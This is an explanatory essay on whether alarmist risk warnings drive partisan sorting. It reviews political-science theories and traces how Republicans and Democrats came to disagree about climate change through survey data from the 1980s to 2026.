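# Does alarmist advocacy polarize technology risk along partisan lines?

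## What partisan sorting is and how a warning could cause it

Partisan sorting happens when a belief comes to line up with party, so that knowing one predicts the other. In the United States, this has happened to beliefs about a few risks, of which climate change is the best known. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) cites a 2015 Gallup survey in which 89 percent of Democrats but only 37 percent of Republicans expected global warming to happen within their lifetime. Most risks never divide the public. *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus* (Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues, 2017) gives medical X-rays, the magnetic fields of power lines and the harm done by smoking as examples of hazards that cause no real public conflict in the country.

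Alarmist warnings are one possible cause of partisan sorting. A warning is alarmist if it stresses catastrophe, urgency or extinction, whether or not it is accurate. People who issue such warnings usually want a law, a treaty or a change in how an industry behaves, and they often need votes from both parties to get it. If alarm itself drives the parties apart, even an accurate warning can make that outcome less likely, and anyone worried about a technology has reason to speak more calmly. A calmer tone won't help if the split has another cause, and it may attract less attention.

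### How a partisan gap widens

The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who give the same answer to a question. In the Gallup survey it was 52 points. The same gap can arise in very different ways, as a hypothetical example shows. In a group of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, half of each party calls a new technology dangerous.

| What happens | Democrats who call it dangerous | Republicans who call it dangerous | Gap | Worried, out of 200 |
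|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Only Republicans change their minds | 50 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| The parties move in opposite directions | 65 | 35 | 30 | 100 |
| Thirty people change party, nobody changes their mind | 65 | 35 | 30 | 100 |
| Both parties grow more worried, Democrats faster | 90 | 60 | 30 | 150 |
| Both parties grow more worried at the same rate | 80 | 80 | 0 | 160 |

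If fifteen unworried Democrats become Republicans and fifteen worried Republicans become Democrats, ordinary polls taken before and after will show the same change as if those thirty people had kept their party and changed their minds about the risk. Only a panel, a survey that returns to the same people, can distinguish the two. A wider gap between the parties also doesn't prove that a warning backfired, because the warning may have alarmed both parties, but one more than the other.

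Panel surveys suggest that people usually change their beliefs to fit their party. Among Americans whose ideology and party came into line between 1994 and 1996, 75 percent had changed how they described their ideology, 9 percent had changed party and 16 percent had changed both (Levendusky 2009, *On-Line Appendix for The Partisan Sort*). On abortion, however, partisans who disagreed with their leaders most often changed neither their view nor their party. Levendusky suspects this is because nearly everyone already knew where they stood. Few people start with views that firm about an unfamiliar technology, so those who disagree with their party about it will probably change their view rather than their party.

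Over longer periods, party membership also changes as older voters die and younger ones choose their party differently. Downey, in *Polarization and partisan sorting*, attributes the growing ideological distance between the parties entirely to such changes in membership. That claim covers decades and Levendusky's figures cover two years, so both processes may be at work. But if a gap opens within a few years of a warning, there has been little time for generations to turn over.

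### Sorting, general alarm and dislike of the other party

General alarm is a rise in worry across the whole public, and it can happen without any sorting, as in the last row of the table. Sorting can also happen without any change in the public's overall views. Fiorina's *The Political Parties Have Sorted* illustrates this with an imaginary electorate of 100 liberals, 100 moderates and 100 conservatives. At first each party contains a large dissenting wing. Later all the liberals are Democrats and all the conservatives are Republicans, yet the country has as many of each as before. Fiorina thinks this is roughly what happened in the United States, where the middle remained but no longer had a place in either party. The American Interest's *America's Polarized Public* (2013) replies to Fiorina that sorting and polarization are "two sides of the same phenomenon". For a single risk, general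 alarm and sorting are easy to distinguish, because a poll can report both the total share of people who are worried and the gap between the parties.

Affective polarization is dislike of the other party and its supporters, as distinct from disagreement about policy. Surveys usually measure it by asking people to rate both parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then subtracting the opposing party's score from their own party's. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that this gap grew from about 23 degrees in 1978 to 41 in 2016, mostly because feelings toward the other party cooled. Two parties can agree that a technology is dangerous and still dislike each other. That dislike matters to anyone issuing a warning, because it gives voters a reason to reject a claim based on who made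 it.

### Four explanations of a split

The simplest explanation is that a frightening message leaves the parties further apart than a calm one, even when the speaker, the facts and the proposed remedy are the same. This requires Republicans and Democrats to respond to fear differently, and it is not obvious why they should. Psychologists disagree about whether dire warnings raise or lower belief in the first place. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) describes a much-cited 2011 experiment in which dire messages offering no solution made people with certain psychological dispositions more skeptical. That effect would create a partisan gap only if those dispositions were more common in one party.

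A second explanation is that voters form their views from party cues, which are signals of where a party's leaders stand. The best-known account of how these cues spread is the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller began from the fact that people differ greatly in how much attention they pay to politics. In his Receive-Accept-Sample model, a voter must first receive a message, which attentive people do far more often. The voter then accepts or rejects it, and tends to resist messages that clash with existing loyalties if he or she can tell which side they come from, which also takes attention. Finally, when a pollster asks, the voter answers from whichever accepted messages happen to come to mind.

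The chance that a message changes a mind is therefore the chance that the person receives it multiplied by the chance that they then accept it. Suppose an attentive voter hears 90 percent of what both parties' leaders say about a risk, and accepts 90 percent of what they hear from the favored side and 10 percent of what they hear from the other. That voter absorbs 81 percent of one side's messages and 9 percent of the other's. An inattentive voter might hear only 20 percent and barely notice who is speaking, accepting 60 percent of what they hear from one side and 50 percent from the other. That voter absorbs nearly equal shares, 12 percent and 10 percent. So when leaders disagree, the most attentive voters should be the first to divide after them, and should end up furthest apart. Attentive voters in both parties should move together if their leaders agree.

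Much of the survey evidence fits this account. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, used a 2008 survey to show that the gap between the parties' voters on global warming, taxes and abortion was widest among the best informed. Within the best-informed quarter, 63 percent of those who wanted to leave Iraq also wanted government action on warming, compared with 11 percent of those who wanted to stay. The two questions have no obvious logical connection, but party leaders could easily have linked them. *Policy Polarization among Party Elites and the Significance of Political Awareness* reports that as party leaders moved apart over time, only well-informed voters became more partisan in their opinions.

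Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives' news consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change but was unrelated to their doubts about evolution. This counts against the possibility that attentive people disagree because they reason their way to different conclusions. If attention simply sharpened conservatives' reasoning about science, it should have predicted both kinds of doubt.

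A signal from the leaders of the party a voter opposes, called an out-party cue, may also push the voter the other way. In *Polarizing Cues*, Nicholson (2012) tested whether leaders attract their own party's voters and repel the other party's, using endorsements by John McCain and Barack Obama in survey experiments during the 2008 presidential election. If out-party cues are strong, a senator who takes up a warning could turn the other party against it even if the senator describes the danger mildly.

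Party leaders have limited influence over their voters' opinions. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports an experiment with 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues. Americans were as open to arguments and evidence when their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. Leaders may shift their voters' initial positions without making them less receptive to arguments. Zaller came to think that his book had overstated the power of leaders. Politicians often guess what the public will want and position themselves accordingly, so their cues can partly reflect public opinion. Zaller also concluded that activists and interest groups, more than scientific experts, bring new issues into the parties. On that view, a movement that warns about a technology could itself start the sorting by becoming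 part of one party's coalition.

The third explanation, cultural cognition, is that people judge risks in ways that fit the values of their groups. In *Fixing the communications failure*, Kahan writes that people who favor hierarchy and individual initiative tend to dismiss environmental dangers, because accepting them would mean restricting commerce and industry, which they admire. People who favor equality and community distrust industry and find the same dangers easy to believe in. Most people can't judge technical evidence for themselves, so they rely on experts who seem to share their outlook.

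The theory predicts that the messenger's apparent values will matter more than the content of the message. Kahan's team tested this with arguments for and against a vaccine mandate, attributed to fictional experts. Some experts had gray hair and wore suits, others had beards and wore denim shirts, and their invented publications hinted at their politics. When each expert argued the position his appearance suggested, people with opposing values moved further apart. When the researchers swapped the arguments, the polarization disappeared. The main difference from Zaller's account is that none of this requires a party leader.

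Kahan does think a contemptuous tone contributes to partisan sorting. When advocates ridicule their opponents as corrupt or irrational, he argues, listeners treat the evidence as a contest between factions. He and his colleagues later used the term "antagonistic meme" for a trope that ties a position on a risk to contempt for another group. A warning can be frightening without being contemptuous, or the reverse, so a test of alarm has to separate the effects of fear and contempt.

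The last explanation is solution aversion, which means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the remedies proposed for it. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed it to explain why Republicans were more skeptical of climate science. In one of their experiments, described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), participants read that temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees during the century and then considered a policy response. Only 22 percent of Republicans believed that warming would be at least that large when the response was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55 percent when it relied on the free market. Democrats' answers did not depend on the policy. Liberals reacted similarly on crime. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

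The difference among Republicans is very large, but the experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. Splitting them by party and remedy leaves a few dozen people in each group, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its estimated size.

Solution aversion happens in individual voters' minds. Its political counterpart is organized opposition, in which companies, trade associations and campaign groups that stand to lose from a remedy spend money and effort casting doubt on the problem. Under both mechanisms, a partisan split should follow proposals for burdensome remedies, and the doubters should be those the remedies threaten. A frightening forecast without such a proposal should leave the parties roughly where they were.

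### Why history alone cannot decide

These causes tend to occur together. For example, a senator might predict a catastrophe and introduce a tax to prevent it. The other party's leaders then denounce both the forecast and the tax in one speech, and the affected industry buys advertisements. All four explanations predict that the gap will widen, so a wider gap alone doesn't show which one is right. The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on climate denial centers on this sort of ambiguity. One account of the record blames a long campaign by conservatives and industry, while Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula put more weight on the signals that Republican voters received from Democratic and liberal leaders.

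Dates help a little in working out what caused the sorting. Fiorina notes that politicians and activists generally sort first and the public follows, sometimes very slowly. On abortion, ordinary Democrats and Republicans took nearly two decades after *Roe v. Wade* to line up with their parties. Zaller's model predicts this order, though the leaders may have moved because a proposal threatened their supporters. The split can also cause the alarm, since campaigners who meet strong opposition may respond with more alarming warnings. Comparing several risks is more informative than looking at dates, especially if some risks frightened the public for years without dividing it.

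Randomized experiments can separate the effects of a warning's tone, speaker and proposed remedy, which often occur together in real controversies. Researchers can randomly assign people to a frightening or a calm version of a warning and keep everything else the same, or keep the wording fixed and change only the speaker or the remedy. To measure polarization, they can compare the gap between the parties under each version. Suppose 60 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans are worried after a calm version. If the figures are 70 and 60 after the frightening version, it has alarmed both groups without widening the gap. If they are 70 and 45, the gap has grown from 10 points to 25.

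The change in the gap between the parties is hard to measure well. In an experiment with 1,000 people, half from each party and half reading each version, the margin of error for the overall effect of tone is about 6 points when opinion is almost evenly divided. The margin for the change in the gap is about 12 points, because measuring it means comparing four groups of 250 people instead of two groups of 500. A study of that size can easily miss a real widening of 5 or 10 points, so a finding of "no significant difference between the parties" is weaker evidence against widening than it sounds.

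People in experiments also can't choose whether to hear a party cue. In *Who Toes the Party Line?*, Kam gave people party cues on a novel issue and found that the least politically aware relied on them most. This result and Zaller's seemingly opposite pattern can both hold, because Kam showed everyone the cues, while outside the experiment the least aware people often never hear them.

More importantly, these experiments leave out other people's reactions to the message. A participant reads one message and answers questions a few minutes later, without seeing a senator take up the cause, an industry organize against it or a cable host mock it. Alarm might divide the parties through such reactions, if frightening language attracts partisan champions or leads to expensive bills that the other side fights. Even if an experiment shows that frightening language does not polarize the people who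 read it, the same language could still divide the parties over ten years of politics.

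## How Republicans and Democrats came to disagree about climate change

American pollsters began asking about climate change before Republicans and Democrats disagreed about it. Their surveys show what members of each party thought when the first public warnings came, and roughly when each party's views changed.

### Little disagreement before the 1990s

The longest record concerns the environment in general. The General Social Survey has asked Americans in most years since the early 1970s whether the country spends too little on protecting the environment. According to AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, Democrats in the mid-to-late 1970s were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say so. Support surged in the 1980s, most of all among Republicans, and the gap closed by the end of the decade. The Society Pages, summarizing an analysis of the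 same survey by McCright, Xiao and Dunlap, instead describes the gap as steady from 1974 to 1990. Both accounts show a small gap that grew substantially only after 1990. In that year, more than 70 percent of both parties wanted more spending, according to AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* Over the next two decades, Republican support fell dramatically while Democratic support hardly changed.

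Worry about global warming followed a similar course. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup surveys from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked how much people worried about six environmental problems, including global warming. In 1990 Republicans, Democrats and independents gave virtually the same answers on all six. Guber combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 18 and estimated the difference between a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican of the same age, education, income, race and sex. It was 1 point in 1990, 2.1 in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010.

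Alarming news about the climate had already reached the public by 1990. As Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser recount in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (2000), the summer of 1988 brought the worst American drought in 50 years, congressional hearings, and a run of news stories about whether global warming was to blame. The next year, members of President George H. W. Bush's administration opposed a climate treaty, and a heated argument followed in the press about whether warming was happening at all. Yet in 1990 the two parties' voters were still equally worried, so neither frightening coverage nor some opposition from a Republican White House had divided them. The episode was short, though, and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill soon drew attention away from the climate.

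Politicians had divided much earlier than voters. Guber points out that votes in Congress on environmental laws had always split along party lines, while researchers found only a faint split among voters. In Zaller's model, a party cue influences only people who receive it, and probably few voters knew how their representatives had voted on air pollution.

Republicans may also react against Democratic presidents. In Washington State University's *Public support for environmental spending hinges on White House*, the sociologist Erik Johnson traces most of the swings in support for environmental spending to Republicans, who "get concerned about overreach" once a Democrat takes office. Support recovered under Ronald Reagan, even though he had campaigned on rolling back antipollution laws. Johnson's account fits the 1990s, when Bill Clinton was president and Republican support fell, but it fits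 the 2000s poorly because the partisan gap on climate change kept widening under George W. Bush.

### The autumn of 1997

The earliest well-documented widening of the partisan gap on climate change took about three months. In the autumn of 1997, President Clinton and Vice President Al Gore wanted public support for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, and opened their campaign on October 6 with a televised White House conference. Krosnick and colleagues had just finished interviewing 688 adults. After the Kyoto meeting, they asked a new sample of 725 adults the same questions. The table shows the answers of people who called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans.

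| Share of strong partisans who said that | Democrats, before | Republicans, before | Democrats, after | Republicans, after | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming had been happening | 73 | 68 | 87 | 69 | 5 to 18 |
| Warming would happen in the future | 75 | 66 | 77 | 55 | 9 to 22 |
| Government should limit air pollution by business | 88 | 84 | 94 | 80 | 4 to 14 |
| Countries receiving US aid should have to cut air pollution | 74 | 67 | 84 | 70 | 7 to 14 |

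These changes don't show up in figures for the whole public, because the campaign sorted opinion by party without causing general alarm. The share of all Americans who thought warming had been happening went from 77 to 79 percent, and the share who expected climate change to be a very or extremely serious national problem went from 33 to 32 percent.

Krosnick and colleagues describe the parties as moving in opposite directions, which is clearly true only of the question about limits on business. On whether warming had been happening, the gap grew because Democrats became surer while Republicans' views stayed the same. On future warming, nearly all the change was an 11-point fall among Republicans. Support for making foreign aid conditional rose in both parties, with a larger increase among Democrats.

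The news coverage gave Republicans little reason to become more doubtful. Between the summer and the autumn, newspaper stories about global warming rose from 214 to 519 and television stories from 12 to 224. In the autumn, 61 percent of the newspaper stories and 79 percent of the television stories asserted at least once that warming was real, while only 15 percent and 8 percent expressed doubt. Krosnick and colleagues conclude that people took their cues from the politicians they trusted, since Clinton and Gore championed the cause while prominent Republicans expressed skepticism. That is plausible, but the campaign also came with a proposal for a costly treaty, and business groups ran advertisements about it. Solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem when one dislikes the proposed solution, would predict much the same movement among Republicans.

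Strong partisans made up only part of each sample, so the figures for them are less reliable. If each of the four groups had about 100 members, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be about 17 points, more than any change in the table. The gap widened on all four questions, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the same people answered all four, so the results are not independent.

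### Three decades of Gallup polls

Gallup first asked a set of questions about global warming in 1997 and has repeated them almost every March since 2001. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) compiles the answers by party up to 2016, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* gives the figures for March 2026. In 1997, 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans said the effects of global warming had already begun, a gap of 4 points. The next table shows how the gap changed on that question and three others.

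| Partisan gap, in points | 2001 | 2008 | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of warming have already begun | 12 | 34 | 34 | 54 |
| Human activity is the main cause | 17 | 32 | 41 | 62 |
| The news generally exaggerates warming | 21 | 42 | 47 | 68 |
| Warming will seriously threaten my way of life | 13 | 23 | 33 | 56 |

The gap widened at first mainly because Democrats changed their views, and later mainly because Republicans did. Between 2001 and 2008, the share of Democrats who said the effects of climate change had begun rose by 15 points, while the Republican share fell by 7. Over the next two years, the share fell in both parties, by 6 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans. Between 2016 and 2026, it rose 7 points among Democrats, to 82 percent, and fell 13 points among Republicans, to 28 percent. A Republican backlash therefore leaves much of the widening unexplained,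 especially before 2008.

The share of Americans who expect warming to threaten their way of life rose from 25 percent in 1997 to 45 percent in 2026. Democrats and independents account for the increase. The share of Republicans who worry "a great deal" about warming fell to 6 percent in 2026, the lowest Gallup has recorded.

Pew Research Center surveys, unlike Gallup's, show almost no change over the last ten years in the share of Republicans who attribute warming mostly to human activity. Kennedy and Pula (2026), in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, report that 75 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans hold this view, compared with 66 and 20 percent in 2016. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Republicans who blame human activity fell from 43 to 28 percent.

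Wording probably explains some of this. Gallup asks people to choose between human and natural causes, while Pew also lets them answer that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they are unsure. Gallup's 2016 figure was also unusually high, up from 35 percent a year earlier. In addition, Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as partisans, while Gallup reports independents separately. Gallup's Republicans would therefore look more skeptical if moderates among them began calling themselves independents after 2016.

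Republican opinion is also less uniform than these gaps suggest. Kennedy and Pula found that 48 percent of Republicans under 30 thought the federal government was doing too little about climate change, compared with 21 percent of those aged 50 and over. Among all Republicans, 54 percent supported American participation in international efforts on the issue.

### The best informed became the most divided

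The partisan gap on climate change is widest among people who are educated or think they understand the subject. Dunlap and colleagues split Gallup's respondents by education. From 2001 to 2008, among people without a college degree, 58 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans said the effects of warming had begun. Among college graduates the figures were 79 and 49 percent, a gap twice as wide. From 2009 to 2016, the gap was 29 points among people without a degree and 45 among graduates.

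The relationship between belief and confidence in one's own understanding was even more striking. From 2010 to 2016, 25 percent of Republicans who said they understood global warming very well thought its effects had begun, compared with 40 percent of other Republicans. Among Democrats, 76 percent of those who said they understood it very well thought so, compared with 68 percent of the rest. Guber found the same pattern in how much people worried about global warming in 2010. She concludes that people divide as they learn what their party's leaders think, and that nothing about the subject itself makes it partisan.

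The survey results from 1997 seem to contradict this. In Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming*, Krosnick and his co-authors divided strong partisans by how much they said they knew about warming. The partisan gap on whether warming had been happening grew from 1 point to 20 among those who knew little or nothing, but only from 9 points to 11 among those who knew a moderate amount or more. These groups were even smaller than those in the first table, so the exact size of each gap means little, but the other three questions showed the same contrast.

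Both patterns could be right if they occurred at different stages. Television ran almost nineteen times as many stories on global warming in the autumn of 1997 as in the summer, so even people who rarely followed the news could hardly miss that a Democratic president had taken it up. Many of them had no settled opinion, while people who already knew something about warming did, and three months of argument didn't change it. In later years, attentive voters would have heard politicians' positions more often than other voters did, and so would have divided gradually by party. This is a conjecture, since no survey followed the same people throughout.

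Tesler has evidence that attention to politics did not always make conservatives more doubtful about climate change. In the 1990s, before the news media depicted climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe what scientists said about global warming. Conservatives who followed the news became the more doubtful group only later. Conservative values can hardly explain the reversal, because they were broadly the same at both times. Cultural cognition could explain it only if something had first linked the issue to one side, and the obvious candidate is what politicians were saying about it.

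### Did Democrats drive Republicans away?

*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues that Democratic politicians did at least as much as Republican politicians to make Republican voters skeptical about climate change. On this account, Republican voters heard Democrats insist that climate change was a serious problem and took the opposite view. Most other accounts assume that these voters learned their skepticism from Republican politicians.

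To test this, Merkley and Stecula needed a measure of skepticism that covered many years. Pollsters ask about climate change irregularly and in different words, and a change of wording alone can move the result by several points. Researchers usually solve this by combining many questions into one index, comparing each question only with earlier uses of the same question. For example, suppose the share of people who doubt warming rises from 20 to 24 percent in one pollster's surveys, and from 35 to 39 percent in another's, which use blunter wording. The index rises because both shares rose, even though their levels differ. Merkley and Stecula built their index from nearly 200 opinion polls. It runs quarterly from 2001 to 2014, with a separate annual version going back to 1986.

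They then used software to analyze news coverage and track possible causes of skepticism over time, including cues from each party's politicians. Cues from politicians, especially Democrats, were associated with the changes in skepticism, including among Republicans.

News coverage from the period makes such a backlash plausible. In The Conversation, Merkley and Stecula describe an analysis of major newspapers, network television and Fox News in which Democratic messages were more common than Republican ones and consistently favored action. Republican messages were ambiguous until Barack Obama's presidency. Only a small fraction of them explicitly denied the scientific consensus.

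The quarterly index covers only about 55 quarters, which makes it hard to separate the effects of influences that rose and fell together. An association between cues and skepticism is also weak evidence that the cues caused the skepticism. Democrats talk most about the climate when they are about to propose a law, and a proposed law also prompts fossil fuel companies to lobby and conservative commentators to object. Republican voters may have been responding to that opposition, or to the law itself, rather than to what Democrats said.

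Merkley and Stecula also ran a survey experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans, and they treat the results as further evidence that voters react against the opposing party. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose workers are not a representative sample of the country. By the time they published in 2020, almost everyone also knew where each party stood on climate change, so one more cue could add little. The same cue would probably have had a larger effect in 1997.

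Tesler's survey experiment suggests that Americans would doubt human-caused warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it. This is compatible with a backlash against Democrats, but it means that Republican politicians also had influence. If they could have reduced their voters' doubts by endorsing the science, then their silence and ambiguity mattered too, even if few of them denied it outright.

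### Al Gore and *An Inconvenient Truth*

Gore left office in 2001 and became the world's best-known campaigner on climate change. His documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in May 2006 and won an Academy Award in 2007. That year he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. If any single alarmist message divided Americans over climate change, Gore's film is the most likely one.

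Merkley and Stecula think it did contribute, mainly because of who Gore was. They report in The Conversation that he appeared in 48 percent of Fox News's climate stories in 2006 and 57 percent in 2007, compared with 13 and 17 percent in the highest-circulation newspapers and 16 and 23 percent on network television. James Inhofe, a Republican senator and the leading climate skeptic in Congress, appeared in none of Fox's climate stories in 2006 and 1 percent in 2007. Conservatives who learned about climate change from Fox would have seen Gore, a Democrat they had probably voted against in the 2000 presidential election, far more often than Inhofe.

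Fox decided how often to put Gore on the air, and its editors and hosts decided how to present him. The network gave him three or four times as much prominence as the newspapers did. So even if viewers were reacting to a cue from the opposing party, a conservative news channel played a large part in conveying it to them.

The table below shows Gallup poll results, compiled by Dunlap and colleagues, that can be used to check the dates. Gallup conducted the first poll two months before the film's release and the next one ten months after it.

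| March of | Republicans: effects have begun | Republicans: worry a great deal | Republicans: news exaggerates | Democrats: worry a great deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 45 | 19 | 52 | 51 |
| 2007 | 46 | 24 | 56 | 58 |
| 2008 | 42 | 21 | 59 | 50 |
| 2009 | 32 | 15 | 68 | 46 |
| 2010 | 29 | 11 | 72 | 45 |

Republicans appeared slightly more worried in the year after the film came out, but the 5-point change is within the margin of error for a few hundred Republicans. The share who thought the news exaggerated the problem rose by 4 points in the first year and 3 in the next. But that share had been climbing since 1997, when it was 37 percent, and had already reached 59 percent in 2004, two years before the film came out. The steepest falls in belief and worry came between 2008 and 2010, two to four years after its release.

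Brulle and Jenkins (2012), in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, reached a similar view of the timing from different data. With Jason Carmichael, they combined all the available polls into a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2011, then estimated how much various factors had affected it. Droughts, hurricanes, heat waves and floods had no effect, while the amount of media coverage, war and the recession had significant effects. The film increased concern strongly but briefly. Statements by the two parties' politicians explained more of the changes in concern than anything else. Brulle and Jenkins describe a "drum-beat" of Republican criticism that began in 2007, after the film's success, and an all-out Republican campaign against climate legislation in the second half of 2009, when concern plummeted.

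Their index covers the whole public, so it can't show whether Republicans and Democrats responded differently to the film. Brulle and Carmichael later studied the subject again with data for 2001 to 2013. Together, the index and the Gallup table suggest that the film itself raised concern among its audience. Any polarizing effect probably came later and less directly, as Republican politicians and commentators responded to Gore, so an experiment that showed people the film and questioned them afterward would miss it.

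Guber is ambivalent about Gore's role. She finds it "tempting" to say that he and other activists emboldened their opponents and helped to politicize the issue. But in her data, worry about air and water pollution declined in parallel with worry about global warming, even though Gore's film was not about water pollution. A recession that made the public give every environmental problem lower priority would better explain the parallel decline, as would a wider Republican turn against regulation. These general causes can't explain the whole partisan gap, however, because in 2010 it was larger for global warming than for any other problem Gallup asked about, whether environmental, economic or foreign.

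We also can't separate the effect of a warning's tone from the effect of its source in Gore's case. His warning was dire, but he was also a former Democratic vice president who wanted strong government action. The same film by a retired Republican senator would have been an informative comparison, but no Republican of that stature made one.

Other countries come closer to providing a comparison. *An Inconvenient Truth* did well at the international box office, and the United Nations panel addressed its reports to every government. AI Impacts describes a 2021 Pew survey that asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they live and work to reduce the effects of climate change. In seven of them, the left and the right did not differ significantly. The gap in the United States was almost twice as large as in any other country surveyed. Partisan hostility in general doesn't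 explain this, since France and South Korea have about as much partisan conflict as the United States but almost no split over the environment.

Tesler found that the United States was also the only country in his comparison where an interest in politics made conservatives more skeptical about climate change and liberals more convinced. People in the other countries heard many of the same warnings, but they mostly had not heard their own leading politicians argue about whether the warnings were true.

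## Whether environmentalists or their opponents caused the climate split

Climate warnings divided Americans but not people in several other rich countries, so the warnings can't be the whole cause. In 2024 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, investigated the other causes, partly to find lessons for people who campaign about AI. His summary of the project, *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, traces the split to decisions that could have gone differently. Climate scientists and environmentalists sought Democratic allies in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans, who were still open to them. Several flawed attempts at legislation followed, and fossil fuel companies took the opportunity to ally with Republicans.

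### Was the split avoidable?

Heninger argues that deep differences between left and right did not cause the split. If they had, the environment should divide people about as much as other issues do, and it should do so in other countries and decades, but in Heninger's account it does neither.

In a 2023 Gallup poll covering 24 issues, whether to put environmental protection ahead of energy development tied with government-guaranteed healthcare for the widest partisan gap. Pew asked the same year which of 21 goals should be a top priority for the president and Congress. The partisan gap was 47 points on protecting the environment and 46 on climate change, about ten points wider than on any other goal. The parties' general drift apart can't explain those extra ten points.

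The seven places without a significant gap in Pew's 2021 survey were Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. Pew also measured partisan conflict in 14 of the countries it surveyed, and Heninger found no correlation between that conflict and the gap on climate change. But the gap Pew measured was in willingness to change how one lives, which is different from believing that humans are warming the planet. *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism* lists Britain with the United States and Australia among the countries where climate change is especially polarized. Heninger also accepts that the environment is a left-wing issue in more countries than it is a right-wing one. The survey is weaker evidence that the American gap could have been zero than that it could have been much smaller.

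The comparison over time is also less decisive than it looks. Republicans favored small government both in the 1980s, when most of their voters wanted more environmental spending, and in the 2000s, when far fewer did. Heninger infers that this belief can't explain the change. But people who dislike taxes and regulation have little to object to until somebody proposes a large tax or a binding limit, and climate policy in the 1980s was mostly research and diplomacy.

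### From Reagan to Kyoto

AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* starts with Ronald Reagan, who took office in 1981 promising less regulation and a much smaller Department of Energy. His administration cut a new center for climate research. Al Gore, then a congressman who had studied under one of the first scientists to work on global warming, led hearings that helped reverse some of the cuts. Later in the decade, the administration did much to create the United Nations climate panel. Reagan also called the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, "a monumental achievement", and the Senate ratified it unanimously.

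Other scholars are more critical of Republican leaders. The legal scholar Daniel Farber agrees that Reagan championed the ozone treaty, and adds that he signed a law requiring the government to plan for possible climate change. But Farber describes Reagan's first years as sharply anti-regulatory and says he moderated only later. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* says more bluntly that American political leaders have resisted both domestic and international action on the climate since the 1980s. These accounts conflict less if one considers what each policy cost. A scientific panel is cheap, and business representatives took part in the ozone negotiations. Republican leaders were willing to study climate change and negotiate about it, but there is much less evidence that they would have accepted expensive limits on fossil fuels.

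The first famous alarmist warning came in the hot, dry summer of 1988. James Hansen, a NASA scientist, said at the time of a congressional hearing that he was "99 percent certain" that the greenhouse effect had arrived. Many climate scientists thought the evidence was not yet that strong and disliked his combative tone, and a few rebuked him publicly. Republican voters did not turn against the cause, as the polls of 1990 show. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush's administration backed the United Nations' framework convention on climate change, and the Senate approved it without recording individual votes.

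Environmental groups changed more than voters did. Global warming became a common cause for groups that already wanted to protect forests, save energy or clean the air, because they could all present their proposals as ways to cut carbon dioxide. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, said that energy conservationists should "ride the global warming issue", since conserving energy was right even if the theory was wrong. People who disliked the proposals could take his remark as a reason to doubt the theory.

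In 1992 Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate and won endorsements from the Sierra Club and other environmental organizations that had mostly stayed out of party contests. The next year his administration proposed the BTU tax, a tax on energy measured in British thermal units. It exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit almost no carbon dioxide, so it was not a carbon tax. To win votes the administration offered exemptions to particular industries, which encouraged others to ask for their own. It finally dropped the proposal and settled for a much weaker tax on gasoline. Members of Congress who had backed the BTU tax suffered for it in 1994, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. Republicans also had other issues to run on, including opposition to a ban on assault rifles, so the energy tax explains only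 part of their victory.

Opponents of climate policy had organized before Clinton took office. In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions. In 1991 the Marshall Institute became the first major conservative think tank to publish skeptical work on climate change. For several years fewer than ten such publications appeared each year, mostly from the Marshall Institute. They became common only in 1996 and 1997. Heninger can't tell whether the think tanks led Republican politicians or followed them.

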